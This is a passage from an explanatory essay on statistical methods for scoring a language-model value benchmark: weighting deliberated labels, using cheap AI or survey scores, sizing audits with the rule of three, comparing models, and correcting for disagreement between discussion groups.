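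Correcting only the labels that were checked and then taking a plain average over the benchmark would make the score too high. After the 62–38 division, the model that copies the survey would score about 98.5%, because most of the wrong labels would still be in place. Averaging over only the 100 deliberated items would make the score too low, since contested items make up 38% of them but only 20% of the benchmark. If the model matched 59 of the 62 consensus labels and 27 of the 38 contested ones, the plain average would be 86%. Weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives 0.8 × 59/62 + 0.2 × 27/38, or about 90%.

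### When survey scores improve the estimate

The weighted average above doesn't use the survey scores, and adding them can make an estimate less precise. Suppose a model matches 97% of the survey labels on consensus items and 55% on contested ones, and that its matches and mismatches are equally likely to flip. Each group's average is more precise when the quantity being averaged varies less from item to item. On consensus items, the variance is 0.071 for the deliberated score $H$ and 0.048 for the correction $H-G$, so using the survey scores helps. On contested items, the variance is 0.25 for the deliberated score and 0.30 for the correction, so the builders would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the survey scores.

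Simulations by Xu, Stanford and colleagues (2018) show a similar pattern in medicine. They compared giving a cheaper test to patients who don't get the best reference test with leaving those patients unverified. When more than 10% of patients had the disease, the cheaper test was better if its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%, and worse if both were below 80%.

To handle weak cheap scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply $G$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that they estimate from the data. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, first divide the items into groups. They expect this to help when the cheap rater is more accurate on some kinds of items than on others. This is true of the survey labels in the running example, which are right on 95% of consensus items and 70% of contested ones.

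The correction may add little once builders have grouped the items well. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted model outputs into ten groups by an AI judge's score before sampling human ratings. The best possible linear correction then reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with a weighted human average and drawing from each group in proportion to its size, which is the 80–20 row of the table.

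### Savings in real data and the problem of starting

In one of their tests on existing datasets, Angelopoulos and colleagues used their policy to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a much smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. To reach a typical error of 0.05, they needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would require. When they kept only the comparisons on which the small model was most or least certain, they needed about 50%. Both raters were AI models, so these savings may not carry over to human deliberation.

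The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a test with human ratings of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document, choosing items by their estimated error was only slightly better than giving every item the same chance of being chosen. The same was true of an image-classification test, although both methods clearly beat using expensive ratings alone. On ratings of summaries, the cheap rater was so poor that even perfect knowledge of its errors would have saved little.

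The policy needs the flip rates before anyone has deliberated. Angelopoulos and colleagues borrowed the figures they needed from a related dataset or bought expensive ratings for the first 200 examples. In the running example, 200 is twice the whole budget, and borrowing would require another value benchmark whose builders had deliberated on both consensus and contested items. Detectors that flag only disagreement can't supply the figures either.

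A small pilot can easily mislead builders. If the flip rate on consensus items is 5%, a pilot with 20 of them will find no flips about 36% of the time. Builders who then conclude that the rate is zero will go back to the original triage rule and never deliberate on consensus items. If they instead assume a rate of 0.1%, the formula assigns 19 deliberations to consensus items and 81 to contested ones. The typical error is then 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 if they had drawn 100 items at random from the whole benchmark.

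Liu and colleagues found a real case of this. Their data covered 19 question-answering systems, with human judgments of whether the evidence supported each of a system's 1,000 answers. For one system, the AI judge was almost certain about the answers it rated highest, so the allocation formula cut that group's human ratings from 25 to five. But people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. The formula increased the squared error for this system by 72%, the worst result among the 19. In the best case, it reduced the error by about 50%.

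One safeguard is to mix the calculated chances with equal chances for all items. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this because an item wrongly thought to be safe would otherwise have a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight. In the running example, averaging the mistaken 19–81 division with the proportional 80–20 one gives roughly 50–50 and cuts the typical error from 4.0 points to 2.6. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture based on how good the error estimates are, so the result is never worse than sampling with equal chances.

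Equal-chance sampling is an easy baseline to beat, however. Liu and colleagues adapted this robust method to their data and found that it had a lower error than equal-chance sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple weighted average for only four. Setting the allocation with a pilot that used part of the budget did worse for every system than basing it only on the AI judge's scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the AI judge's scores alone for 17 systems, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

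The intervals can fail because a pilot's results affect how much weight those results get. If a pilot happens to find no flips among consensus items, the builders may add few more deliberations there, and the pilot's result then dominates that group's average. Builders without reliable flip rates are probably better off with the proportional division, which needs no pilot. In the running example, its typical error is 2.7 points, close to the best possible 2.5.

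### What an audit can establish

Some builders will still want to spend most of their deliberations on contested items and use an audit sample to check that the consensus labels are safe. Suppose they draw 60 consensus items at random, hold deliberations on them, and find no flips. If the true flip rate is $f$, the chance of this result is roughly $(1-f)^{60}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

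so the audit is still compatible with a flip rate of nearly 5%. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when none of $n$ patients has a side effect and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about $3/n$. For 60 patients or items, that is 5%.

A flip rate of 5% on 800 items means 40 wrong labels, as many as in the running example. These could raise or lower a model's score by up to four points, and models A and B from the earlier comparison are only 2.6 points apart on the full benchmark. A clean audit of 60 items is therefore too small to rule out enough wrong labels to change their ranking.

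The rule of three requires about 300 audits with no flips to show that the flip rate is below 1%. For a benchmark with 800 consensus items, about 250 are enough, because the builders will then have checked almost a third of the items. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports, where a count of zero is stronger evidence when it covers nearly the whole population. But the triage proposal needs only 200 deliberations for all the contested items, so adding 250 audits would more than double the total.

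An audit that finds flips also leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Three flips in 60 suggest a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 8 to 111 wrong labels. Still, the flips show that the consensus labels need correcting, and they may suggest which kinds of items to check. If all three concern diseases that people wrongly think are contagious, the builders can put similar items into a separate group and give them a higher chance of deliberation.

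The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If the builders split 60 clean audits equally among items on health, family life and public spending, each topic has only 20, and the flip rate in any of them could still be about 14%.

An audit that finds no errors is also only as reliable as its deliberations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none. If the briefing on the public pool doesn't mention that psoriasis isn't contagious, and nobody in the group knows it, the label will pass the audit.

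### Comparing two models

An allocation that improves individual scores can make rankings worse. In Liu and colleagues' data, the formula based on the AI judge's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems when each had 250 human ratings. But it identified the best system in 97.2% of simulated evaluations, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 ratings per system, it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between scores, and the formula doesn't minimise those errors.

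In a value benchmark with two possible verdicts per item, two models that give the same verdict on an item get the same score, whatever the label is. Builders who only want the difference between the models' scores can therefore deliberate only on the items where the models disagree. If A and B disagree on 150 of the 1,000 items, deliberating on all 150 gives the exact difference, and deliberating on a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate.

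Deliberating only on items where the two models disagree doesn't give either model's own score, because wrong labels remain wherever the models agree. Putting the new labels into the benchmark would also let the models' answers influence which labels the builders correct. Adding a third model would require more deliberations, because it would disagree with the others on different items.

### Scores for each group and for a stated population

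A single overall score doesn't show how much of it comes from contested items. The FDA recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups, as fractions and percentages with 95% confidence intervals. A value benchmark could report results for consensus and contested items separately in the same way. It could also publish each group's size and the chances of deliberation so that others can check the weights.

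Group scores are less precise than the overall score. In the 62–38 division, the margin of error for the model that copies the survey is about 5 points overall, 5 on consensus items and 13 on contested ones. To reduce the contested margin to 5 points, the builders would have to deliberate on about 124 of the 200 contested items.

The groups can also consist of people. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimated separate averages for different age groups' ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They used a language model's ratings as the cheap score and collected more human ratings from groups whose ratings the model predicted badly. On politeness, this raised the average number of ratings from people aged 50 and over from 9.2 to 12.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points.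 But the average error across age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. Builders who care most about the group with the least reliable estimate may accept this trade-off.

With separate scores for consensus and contested items, users can calculate a score for their own purposes. If 5% of the moral questions that a company's customers ask are contested, models A and B from the earlier comparison score

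$$0.95 \times 97 + 0.05 \times 55 = 94.9 \qquad 0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 70 = 89.0$$

Builders can also re-weight individual items. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each item's contribution by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P$ is the item's share of the population of interest and $Q$ is its share of the sample. If contested items make up half of a benchmark but a fifth of the population, each one gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each consensus item gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. These weights make the average less precise. If scores vary by the same amount in both groups, 1,000 weighted items give about as precise an average as 735 equally weighted ones.

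Weights can't make up for kinds of items that the builders left out, so they can't correct a benchmark that contains no contested items. Re-weighting also assumes that the contested items in the benchmark resemble those in the population. A model that does well on disputes between neighbours may do badly on disputes about taxes, even if people are as divided on one as on the other.

### Whether benchmarks have a population

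A sceptic could object that these methods come from surveys and medicine, where a population of voters or patients exists independently of the study, whereas nobody has a list of all moral questions. Even their number is unclear, since "Is it wrong to read another person's messages?" can be one item or a hundred, depending on how many cases the benchmark's builders distinguish.

Benchmark practice gives this objection some force. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the articles defined a set of tasks and drew from it at random, and only 7% relied on random sampling alone. When items were not drawn at random, weighting them to represent a larger set would require guessing how the builders chose them.

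An audit doesn't need a population larger than the benchmark itself. The calculations for the hypothetical benchmark treat its 1,000 items as the whole population, and the audit estimates what the score would be if people deliberated on all of them. Builders have the full list and can sample from it at random, so the result is valid for that list even if they chose the items by personal judgment.

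Claims about items beyond the benchmark's list require a defined population of items. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes the quantity evaluators want, usually performance on similar tasks, from the observed score they use to estimate it. The builders of a value benchmark could define the wanted quantity as agreement with deliberated judgment on the moral questions that users asked a particular chatbot in a given month. They could then draw items from those conversations, but they would still have to decide what counts as a moral question.

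If a benchmark's designers can't agree on a population of items, they can publish separate scores for consensus and contested items and show how the ranking depends on the weights. A model that scores higher on both groups leads under any mixture of the two. Model A leads Model B only if contested items make up less than about 32% of the total, so anyone who claims that A is better needs a reason to think the share is lower than that.

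### When discussion groups disagree with each other

The calculations so far assume that deliberation on an item always produces the same label, but another group might reach a different verdict. Suppose the public would split 60 to 40 on an item after deliberation, and a group of 11 votes like a random sample of that informed public. The minority view will win in about one group in four. Taking the majority verdict of three groups reduces this error rate to 15%, and using five groups reduces it to 10%. If the split were 95 to 5, a single group would almost never get it wrong.

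Such errors can make a label seem to flip when deliberation has no real effect, or hide a real flip. They also don't cancel out when the builders average over many items. If a model agrees with the true deliberated label on a share $a$ of the items and each label is wrong with probability $e$, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A model with a true agreement of 90% scores only 82% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and deliberating on more items in the same way won't change that.

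Repeated groups let builders measure the error rate and correct for it. If each group's label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other's, two groups that discuss the same item disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Disagreement on 18% of the repeated items therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Solving the formula above for $a$ then gives (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 90%. Builders should estimate the error rate separately for consensus and contested items, because groups are more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict when opinion is closely divided.

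How many deliberations to repeat depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues distinguish variation within an item, such as differences between its raters, from variation across items. Having more groups deliberate on the same item reduces only the first kind, while deliberating on new items reduces both kinds in the average. Builders who want an average therefore need to repeat only a random subset, enough to estimate the error rate, while those who want correct individual labels should repeat the deliberation on every closely divided item. A full Deliberative Poll already splits its participants into many small groups, so organisers can measure how much the groups differ by recording each group's votes separately.

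Using the same group for several items saves money but creates another dependence between verdicts, because one persuasive participant can influence all of them. If each group discusses ten items and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 deliberations is about as precise as the average of 53 independent ones. Randomly assigning both consensus and contested items to each group at least prevents an unusual group from distorting the results for only one kind of item.
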